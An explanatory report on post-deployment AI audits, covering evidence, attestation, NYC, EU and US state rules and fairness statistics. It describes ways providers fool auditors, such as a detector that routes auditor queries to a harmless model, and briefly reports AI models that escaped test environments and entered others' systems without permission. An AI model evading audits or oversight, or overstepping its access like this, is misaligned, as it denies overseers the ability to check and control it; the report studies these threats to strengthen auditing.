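# How AI systems are audited after deployment: audits, attestation, access control and their limits

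## What is an AI audit, and what counts as evidence?

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria. It ends in a reasoned conclusion about whether the system or organisation meets them. Companies commission audits to satisfy a law or reassure a customer, and regulators, journalists and academics also carry out their own.

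Auditing is much older than AI. Its best-known form is the audit of company accounts. According to Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made these audits commonplace in the United States as a way to detect fraud. The news organisation ProPublica carried out an early and much-cited audit of an algorithm when it investigated software that scored US defendants on their risk of reoffending; *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses this investigation as an example. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools every year.

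Auditors can examine a system before or after its release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that the later check matters because data, users and surrounding software change, and because many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only in use.

### The parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has the most exact vocabulary. It defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" of obtaining evidence and judging from it how far the criteria are met. A CV-screening tool can illustrate the five most important terms. Suppose an employer uses one that reads each application, scores it from 0 to 100, and passes only those scoring above 70 to a recruiter.

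The **auditee** is the organisation under audit. Here it could be the employer or the software vendor. The choice matters because the vendor controls the scoring model, while the employer controls the cut-off.

The **auditor** is whoever conducts the audit, in this case an outside firm.

The **criteria** are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. One possible criterion is the four-fifths rule, which Vadlamani and colleagues give as an example of a fairness standard that regulators have specified. Under this rule, each group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's.

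The **evidence** is the records, statements and other information that are relevant to the criteria and that the auditor can verify. The firm obtains a year of scores and the applicants' sex, and finds that 30% of men and 22.5% of women passed.

The **conclusion** comes from comparing the evidence with the criteria. Dividing 22.5 by 30 gives 0.75, which is below 0.8, so the tool with its cut-off at 70 did not meet the rule for women that year.

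That conclusion doesn't cover race, whether high scorers turn out to be good employees, or the new version that the vendor installed in January. It also depends on the criterion used. ProPublica and the developer of the software that predicted reoffending reached opposite conclusions from the same data because they defined fairness differently.

Auditors also have to state how sure they are. For the largest online platforms and search engines, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) allows three conclusions on each obligation: positive, positive with comments, and negative. All three require "reasonable" assurance, which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. An auditor who can't reach that level must explain why in the audit report. For the leading AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four grades of confidence called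 AI Assurance Levels.

### Neighbouring activities

People often use "audit" loosely to mean an evaluation, monitoring, a certificate or an internal review. Brundage and colleagues define an *evaluation* as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or its operator. Running 5,000 invented CVs through the screening tool and reporting the pass rates is an evaluation. The results become audit evidence once an auditor compares them with a criterion and takes responsibility for a conclusion. *Monitoring* is ongoing measurement while the system is in use, such as a weekly chart of pass rates, and doesn't require anyone to draw a conclusion. A *certificate* is a document that a certification body issues after an audit, usually giving the conclusion without the evidence. In an *internal review*, staff look over their own or their colleagues' work, perhaps without fixed criteria.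 An internal audit is more demanding because ISO's definition requires every audit to be independent and documented, including those an organisation carries out on itself.

Much published AI auditing would count as evaluation on these terms. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and reviewed the 58 on audits of whole AI systems, not only models. They used aerospace as a benchmark, where certification requires independent external auditors, a traceable, standardized process, and evidence from tests at the same level as the requirement. They found large gaps between AI audits and these expectations. Nearly two-thirds of the papers proposed an audit method without applying an existing one.

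The aerospace condition about levels is easy to overlook. If the requirement concerns who gets an interview, testing only the scoring model will miss a fault in the software that extracts text from PDF files. Davis and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 57% of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system.

### Who audits, and with what access

ISO classifies audits by how the auditor is related to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor is someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer. For example, the employer might send its own specialists to inspect the CV vendor before renewing the contract. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent body such as a certification firm or a regulator.

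Cen and Alur distinguish independent auditors by whether the auditee hires them. They call a hired firm an "external" auditor and reserve "third-party" for those the auditee does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. Most other writers use "third-party" more broadly, for any auditor independent of both the developer and the user of the system, whoever pays the fee. Under the EU's platform rules, the platform contracts its auditor, so that auditor is external in Cen and Alur's terms but third-party in the broader sense. Brundage and colleagues also use the broader sense, but they treat payment by the auditee as a threat to independence and want auditors to disclose financial ties.

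What an auditor can find out depends on access, for which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) supplies widely used definitions:

- **Black-box access** lets the auditor submit inputs and study the outputs, for example by sending in the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name.
- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the inside. This might include the probabilities behind an answer, or some of the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes while processing an input.
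- **White-box access** opens the whole model: its activations, its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and the ability to train it further.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as code, documentation and internal test results.

Definitions of access levels vary slightly. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, so an auditor promised "white-box access" would do well to have the contract list what that includes. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams tend to have white-box access and trusted third-party auditors grey-box access. Regulators have either white-box or grey-box access, while outside researchers and ordinary users have only black-box access.

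### Kinds of evidence

US government auditors classify evidence as physical, documentary or testimonial, according to the *Requirements* on evidence from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. A finer division is more useful for AI systems.

| Kind | Who produces it | What it can show | How it could be false or stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: policies, design records, board minutes | The auditee | What the organisation decided, promised and knew | Staff ignore the policy; the authors left out bad results; the text describes an earlier version |
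| Interviews | Staff, managers and users, in answer to the auditor | How people do the work in practice | Interviewees forget, protect colleagues or know only their own part; procedures change afterwards |
| Test results | The auditor or the auditee | How the system responds to chosen inputs under stated conditions | The test copy differs from the live system; the inputs are unlike real ones; an update changes the behaviour |
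| Logs | The running system, usually on machines the auditee controls | Which actions the system took, and when | Someone alters entries; some actions never enter the log; old entries reflect old settings |
| Internal model data: weights, activations | The developer or the auditor, using analysis tools | What information a model represents on the way to its output | The tool mislabels what it finds; the data come from the wrong model or case; retraining changes the model |
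| Hardware or cryptographic proofs | A chip, or software that the auditee runs | That certain software was loaded, or that a certain computation gave a certain result | An attacker has extracted the signing key; the proof covers the wrong statement; the auditee has since replaced the software |

The auditee makes, hosts or passes on most of this material. The European Commission's rules therefore define "misstatement" broadly, to include omissions and errors, intentional or not, in the data an auditee reports and in the testing environment it provides. The standard example of deception during testing is Volkswagen, which was found in 2015 to have sold cars with software that behaved differently during emissions tests. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same deception is possible with an opaque machine-learning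 model. A vendor of CV-screening software could give the auditor a carefully balanced version and sell employers a different one.

An operator can chain log entries together cryptographically so that any later alteration is detectable. But an action that was never logged leaves no gap in the chain, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, so the chain cannot show that the log is complete.

Internal model data are risky as evidence because they look authoritative. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model act as an auditor and write reports on 60 passages of AI policy, citing the evidence it was given. When Yoo attached internal data from a different case, the reports cited 9.65 items of evidence on average, almost as many as the 10.13 they cited with the right data. Human reviewers scored 39 of the 60 reports at 4 or more out of 5 for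 both correctness and misuse of evidence, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The experiment shows that a report can be right about its subject while much of the evidence it cites is irrelevant. It used a small model on a reading task, so it doesn't measure how human auditors would perform.

### Two meanings of attestation

Accountants and computer engineers mean different things by "attestation". To an accountant, it is a professional's signed opinion on whether a claim or a set of controls meets its criteria. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) lists "attestation engagements" in this sense beside financial audits. Such an engagement produces an *assurance report*.

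To an engineer, attestation is a measurement that a machine makes and signs. A chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the hardware. The procedure is called *remote attestation* when someone checks the signature from a distance.

For the CV tool, an accountant might attest that the vendor approved every change to its model between January and June. This is a judgement based on samples and interviews, and it may be mistaken. The vendor's server might attest that it loaded version 4.2 at nine o'clock this morning. This involves no judgement, but it doesn't show whether version 4.2 treats women fairly. The same limit applies to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The vendor could use one to prove that the approved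 model gave a particular CV its score, while keeping the model secret. Scaramuzza and colleagues state that an auditor must still assess what this means for compliance.

### Sufficient and appropriate

Auditors judge evidence by its *sufficiency* and *appropriateness*. The clearest statement of these tests comes from financial auditing, in *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of US listed companies. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence. Auditors need more evidence when the risk is higher, and less corroboration when the evidence is better. Appropriateness is the quality of evidence, meaning its relevance to the question and its reliability.

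Sufficiency matters because auditors seldom look at everything. The 2018 edition of ISO's guidelines bases evidence on samples because an audit has limited time and resources. Suppose the auditor of the CV tool samples 40 men and 40 women from the log and finds that 12 men and 9 women passed. The ratio is 0.75, as before, but the gap is only three people, and chance would often produce a gap that large. If the auditor sampled 4,000 of each and found that 1,200 men and 900 women passed, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

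A bigger sample doesn't help if the vendor picked the CVs. According to the PCAOB, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. EU platform auditors choose the size and method of their samples without interference from the auditee, and the sample has to represent the whole audit period, including any changes to the service. If the vendor updated the tool in June, CVs from March are evidence at most for the months before the update. Under a rule described in WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), US auditors must also evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from an outside source and passed on to them.

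Even reliable evidence may not answer the auditor's question. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) audits an AI companion with a memory and the way it describes itself to users. The auditor could use user ratings to establish which self-descriptions people accepted, and code and logs to establish which mechanisms had actually run. The auditor needed both to find a claim that users accepted even though the mechanism behind it had not run.

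Appropriate evidence also goes out of date. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says it stays valid only while the operating conditions remain materially unchanged. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion about a leading AI company's systems may become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds.

### AI agents

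The screening tool takes one CV and returns one number. An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human input between them. A recruitment agent might read the CV, search the web for the applicant's publications, write to referees, rank the candidates and book the interviews. A *transcript* is the record of one such run, including its inputs, reasoning, actions and the results of those actions.

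An auditor of the agent can still compare pass rates, but would miss much of what could go wrong by looking only at those. The agent could pass men and women at equal rates and also, around the fifteenth step, email an applicant's current employer for a reference. Someone would have to read the transcript, or have software search it, to find that email.

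## Which laws and agreements require audits, and how often?

Laws that require audits of AI systems in use usually require one a year. New York City requires yearly audits of automated hiring tools, the EU requires them for the largest online platforms, and Illinois will require them for the leading AI developers from 2028. Most of the EU AI Act and the new statutes in California and New York State rely instead on companies to assess themselves and to report serious incidents within days.

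### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, lets an employer use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer hires the auditor, who compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024), a field study of the law, gives the fine as $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but notes that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per system, per applicant or per job posting.

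The law sets no pass mark. A CV-screening tool that passes women at 0.75 times the rate of men would comply once the employer had published that figure, although rejected applicants could still sue under federal discrimination law. As Cen and Alur point out, the city's rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Official guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers, which *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises because it blurs the differences between positions. If a tool favoured men for warehouse jobs and women for office jobs, the two biases could cancel out in the pooled figure.

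Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit.

This discretion makes compliance very hard to measure. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates across 391 employers, including 14 reports and 12 notices among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City. An employer without a report may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, and an outsider can't tell which. The study calls this situation "null compliance".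 The missing reports therefore don't show that about 95% of employers broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports below the four-fifths line of 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers for a companion study that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding a bad result could save an employer money. The fine for one violation running every day is at most $547,500 a year, while a published bad ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. *Null Compliance* can't prove that employers hid bad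 results, but its data are what one would expect if they did.

A later count by Gerchick et al. (2025) found more audits, though still few. They collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached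 the department.

Misrouted calls matter a great deal here, because the department mostly waits for complaints before it acts. *Null Compliance* blames the law for this, on the ground that it gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed. In the account by Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely uses it. (Timko and Schmidt write for a consultancy that sells such audits, so it gains if employers take the law more seriously.)

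The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including monitoring whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

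Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (Unruh, Chapin and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, describes a department with a larger budget, a new data-analysis division and a commissioner who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

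The EU's Digital Services Act applies to algorithms that recommend videos, target advertisements and estimate users' ages, though it also covers more than AI. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers their obligations under the Act and any voluntary codes they have joined.

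If the auditor's opinion is less than positive, the report must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them, according to the text reprinted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform then has one month to set out how it will respond. It must publish the report, with confidential material removed, within three months of receiving it. A negative opinion carries no automatic penalty, but the European Commission receives the report and decides whether to open a case, which can end in a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

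*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first round of audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The study focused on three sets of obligations that concern algorithms. The accountancy firm EY audited the first three platforms, and KPMG audited TikTok.

The auditors applied the same rules in different ways. One provision bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows with "reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. For Facebook and Instagram, EY took reasonable certainty to mean the age the user had typed in. For YouTube, EY reported checking that the system distinguished minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but the public report gave no method or error rate. The Facebook and Instagram reports were almost identical, although the two services have different users.

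KPMG was more candid about TikTok, as the EU's rules for auditors require. It said it could not get enough evidence about every change to the recommender system to establish that users' settings had worked throughout the period. Solarova and colleagues found that admissions like this came with negative conclusions, while unsupported claims of success received positive ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who compares platforms by their audit opinions, since TikTok may look worse than the others partly because its auditor was franker.

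The evidence is limited because Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, and EY may have put its accuracy figures in a confidential annex. They also studied the first round of audits, and later rounds may be better. Their objection to the timing is harder to answer. The auditors borrowed their methods from accountancy, where a control that works today will normally work tomorrow unless someone changes it. But a recommender system keeps retraining on new data, and platforms constantly run experiments on it. The reports also appeared in the last months of 2024, though the period they covered had ended in June.

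### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main check is a conformity assessment, which the provider (usually the developer) must carry out before selling a "high-risk" system. High-risk systems include those for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement listed in the Act's Annex III, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The assessment compares the system with the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and, for most Annex III systems, enters the system in an EU database. The technical documentation stays private unless an authority asks for it.

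*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) expects the vast majority of Annex III providers to assess themselves, because only biometric systems on that list require a third-party assessment. The vendor of a CV-screening tool, for example, would assess its own tool. AI in a regulated product needs an outside assessment if EU safety law already requires one for that product.

The Act doesn't require anyone to repeat the assessment every year, but the provider has to redo it after a "substantial modification" of the system. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) argues that the Act doesn't state how confident anyone should be that a system conforms, or for how long. This is right about self-assessment, since a provider's own declaration has no end date, but certificates from outside assessors expire after at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products.

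After release, the Act relies on three sources of information:

- **Logs.** High-risk systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. An investigator who arrived eight months after an event might therefore find that the company had lawfully deleted the record.
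- **Monitoring.** Providers must have a plan for collecting data on how their systems perform in use. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), the aim is to evaluate whether the systems continue to comply. The Act sets no interval for this. Deployers must monitor the system too, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.
- **Incident reports.** Providers must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, and within two days in the gravest categories, according to Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents*. *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a guide for software developers, gives ten days as the limit when someone has died. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains.

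An authority that finds that a system presents a risk can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes the deadline as 15 working days or less. A large company that breaches the high-risk requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Hardly any of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards. Without those standards, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance before the criteria were settled.

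Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, which postpones only parts of the Act's Chapter III, including the logging rules. The duties to monitor systems and report incidents are in Chapter IX, so they formally began to apply in August 2026. But the definition of a high-risk system is in the postponed part, so these duties probably have no systems to apply to before December 2027.

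A high-risk system that is on the market before the new dates comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that released its CV-screening tool in 2026 and left the design alone could stay outside the rules indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents*. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

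### State laws on frontier developers

Three US states have passed laws aimed at developers of the most capable, or "frontier", models, but only Illinois requires an outside audit. Its SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

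California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

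Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary once a year. The definition of an incident is very narrow. It covers four situations:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
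2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

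The theft of a leading model's weights would therefore not be reportable in itself if nobody was hurt. The same seems true of the four cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions these cases and reports no injuries or deceived developers.

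New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The payments news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino, the accord calls for each company to have four layers of control: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports.

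The accord originally had no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, because the White House said only that the companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post.

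The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Stan points out that it sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract in December and still have no completed audit a year later. The deadline for hiring auditors is also, oddly, a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably audit against.

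### What weak duties can still achieve

*Null Compliance* criticizes Local Law 144 but credits it with creating work for auditors, giving them a place to try out methods, and making information about some hiring tools public for the first time. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) likewise expects the EU's platform rules, together with similar British ones, to lay the foundations of an auditing industry. The argument is that weak early laws can help to train the experienced auditors a stricter law would need.

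Another defence is that some companies change their behaviour without being fined. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers avoided automated hiring tools because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. One employer in the *Null Compliance* survey used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, since the recruiters who replaced the software may also be biased, and no one has to audit them.

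I think the best argument for requiring audits is that outsiders can correct a bad audit if it is published. Because the audits were on public websites, the Comptroller could find 17 potential problems that the city had missed. Platforms also have to publish their audit reports, so Solarova and colleagues could show that auditors had applied one rule in incompatible ways. This argument doesn't support the White House accord much, because its auditors report to the company's own board.

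### The intervals compared

| Regime | What it requires | Interval or deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Independent bias audit, with a public summary | Every year | In force since July 2023 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Independent audit of the largest platforms, with a public report | Every year | In force; first reports in late 2024 |
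| EU AI Act: conformity assessment | Mostly self-assessment | Before sale, and after a substantial modification | Applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
| EU AI Act: logs | Automatic recording of events | Continuous; logs kept for at least six months | Same dates |
| EU AI Act: serious incidents | Report to the national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest categories | Formally in force, but probably without effect until the same dates |
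| SB 53 (California) | Review of the safety framework | Every year | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Summary of risks from internal use | Normally every three months | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York State) | Report of a critical safety incident | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
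| SB 315 (Illinois) | Independent audit of large frontier developers | Every year | Audits begin in 2028 |
| White House accord | Hiring of an external auditor | By 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit | Voluntary |

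## What can an auditor learn from a system's outputs, and when are its internals needed?

An outside auditor who sees only a system's outputs can measure whether it treats groups of people differently, and with enough cases the measurement is precise. Outputs are much weaker evidence when the company wants to pass the audit without fixing the system, or when a model hides the fault. Researchers disagree about how much examining the system's internals helps in these situations, and experiments so far have had mixed results.

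### How an audit of outputs works

Suppose that an outside firm audits the CV-screening tool from the earlier examples for bias between men and women. It would go through six steps:

1. **Choose the criteria.** The firm decides what to measure and what result would count as a failure. It should do this before seeing any answers, or it could pick whichever measure gives the result it wants.
2. **Obtain the inputs.** It can use real applicants' CVs or write pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name. Pairs show whether the name itself changes the score. Real CVs pick up differences from any cause, such as a penalty for career breaks.
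3. **Query the system.** It submits the CVs and records each answer, with the date and the version of the tool.
4. **Compare groups or cases.** It works out how often the tool passes men and women, or how often the two CVs in a pair get different answers.
5. **State the uncertainty.** It calculates how far chance could have moved the result.
6. **Report.** It gives the result together with the method, so that someone else can repeat the test.

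Auditors commonly use three measures in the comparison step. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members whom the tool passes. Its *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish this ratio, and under the four-fifths rule it should be at least 0.8. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between two groups' selection rates.

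Suppose the tool passes 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, the gap is five percentage points, and the impact ratio is 0.75. A tool that passed 90% of men and 85% of women would have the same gap but a ratio of 0.94, so whether a tool looks acceptable can depend on which measure is used.

A ratio of 0.75 is below 0.8, but another 2,000 applicants would have given a slightly different figure. The usual way to allow for this is to work with the natural logarithm of the ratio. Its standard error is √(1/150 − 1/1,000 + 1/200 − 1/1,000), or about 0.098. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 0.75 and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.91. The whole interval is below 1, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the tool passes men more often. But it extends both above and below 0.8, so the auditor can't tell whether the true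 ratio breaks the four-fifths rule. At the same selection rates, the audit would need about 9,000 applicants of each sex for the whole interval to fall below 0.8.

The interval is much wider when the groups are small. With 100 applicants in each group and the same rates, it would run from 0.41 to 1.38, so the auditor couldn't even tell which group the tool favoured.

When an interval is inconclusive, the result of the audit depends on who has the burden of proof. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) points to the parallel between auditing and hypothesis testing, including the burden of proof. The tool with the interval of 0.62 to 0.91 passes if the auditor has to show that it breaks the rule, but fails if the vendor has to show that it complies.

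### The COMPAS dispute

Two auditors can also disagree about identical outputs without either making a mistake, as ProPublica and the developer of the reoffending software did. In 2016 ProPublica used records from Broward County in Florida to argue that the software, COMPAS, was biased against Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, contested this, as Vadlamani and colleagues recount. These are the counts that ProPublica published, where "higher risk" means a medium or high score and "reoffended" means within two years:

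| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share labelled higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share who did not reoffend | 805 of 2,174 (37%) | 349 of 854 (41%) |

ProPublica relied on the middle row. Among people who stayed out of trouble, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Northpointe relied on the bottom row, where higher-risk labels were wrong about equally often for both groups, and slightly less often for Black defendants. For Black defendants, the numerator in both rows is the 805 people who were labeled higher-risk but stayed out of trouble. The denominator is everyone in that group who stayed out of trouble in the middle row, and everyone in it who was labeled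 higher-risk in the bottom row.

No adjustment to the software could have satisfied both sides. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of higher-risk labels that prove correct, and *c* the share of reoffenders who get such a label. The share of non-reoffenders who get a higher-risk label must equal *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*. If two groups have the same *v* and *c* but different *p*, this share must differ between them. The only exceptions are a perfect predictor and one that gives nobody a higher-risk label.

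Access to all of Northpointe's code would not have settled its dispute with ProPublica, because the two disagreed about which row mattered.

### How outputs can mislead

These calculations assume that the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else, but a company can hide a gap by altering very few of the auditor's answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of altered answers must be at least the excess gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group. In an audit with 400 queries split evenly between two groups, a company can hide an excess of 0.01 by altering two answers. The CV vendor could raise its ratio from 0.75 to exactly 0.8 by altering 10 of 2,000 answers so that ten more women pass.

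To do this, the company has to know which queries come from the auditor. It often does, because regulators usually announce their audits. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report about Japanese regulators who were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. According to Reuters, Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. The regulators then saw a cleaner platform than Meta's users did.

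Software can also spot an auditor. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack that pairs a biased classifier with a detector. The detector looks for queries that differ statistically from the classifier's training data, as an auditor's invented cases tend to, and sends them to a harmless model instead. Companies that supply the evidence themselves can fool auditors even more easily. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that they can publish a biased sample of their decisions as proof of fairness.

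One defence is to plant "canaries", queries whose true answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from submitting them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the company alters the answer to a canary, the auditor catches it. But this works poorly if the company changes only a few answers. If the CV vendor altered ten answers in 2,000, an auditor with 50 canaries that the vendor couldn't recognise would have about a 22% chance of catching it.

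Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding the audit inside a larger set of queries. The company answers all of them and commits to its answers cryptographically. The auditor then retrieves a random subset by a method that conceals which answers it is reading, so the company has to falsify answers across the whole set. Suppose the auditor reads 400 of 2,000 answers. By the paper's formula, the company would have a 95% chance of hiding the excess of 0.01 if it altered about 220 answers, where two were enough before, though fewer than 220 may be enough. In tests on three datasets, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But where the smaller group made up only 8% of the data, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 canaries.

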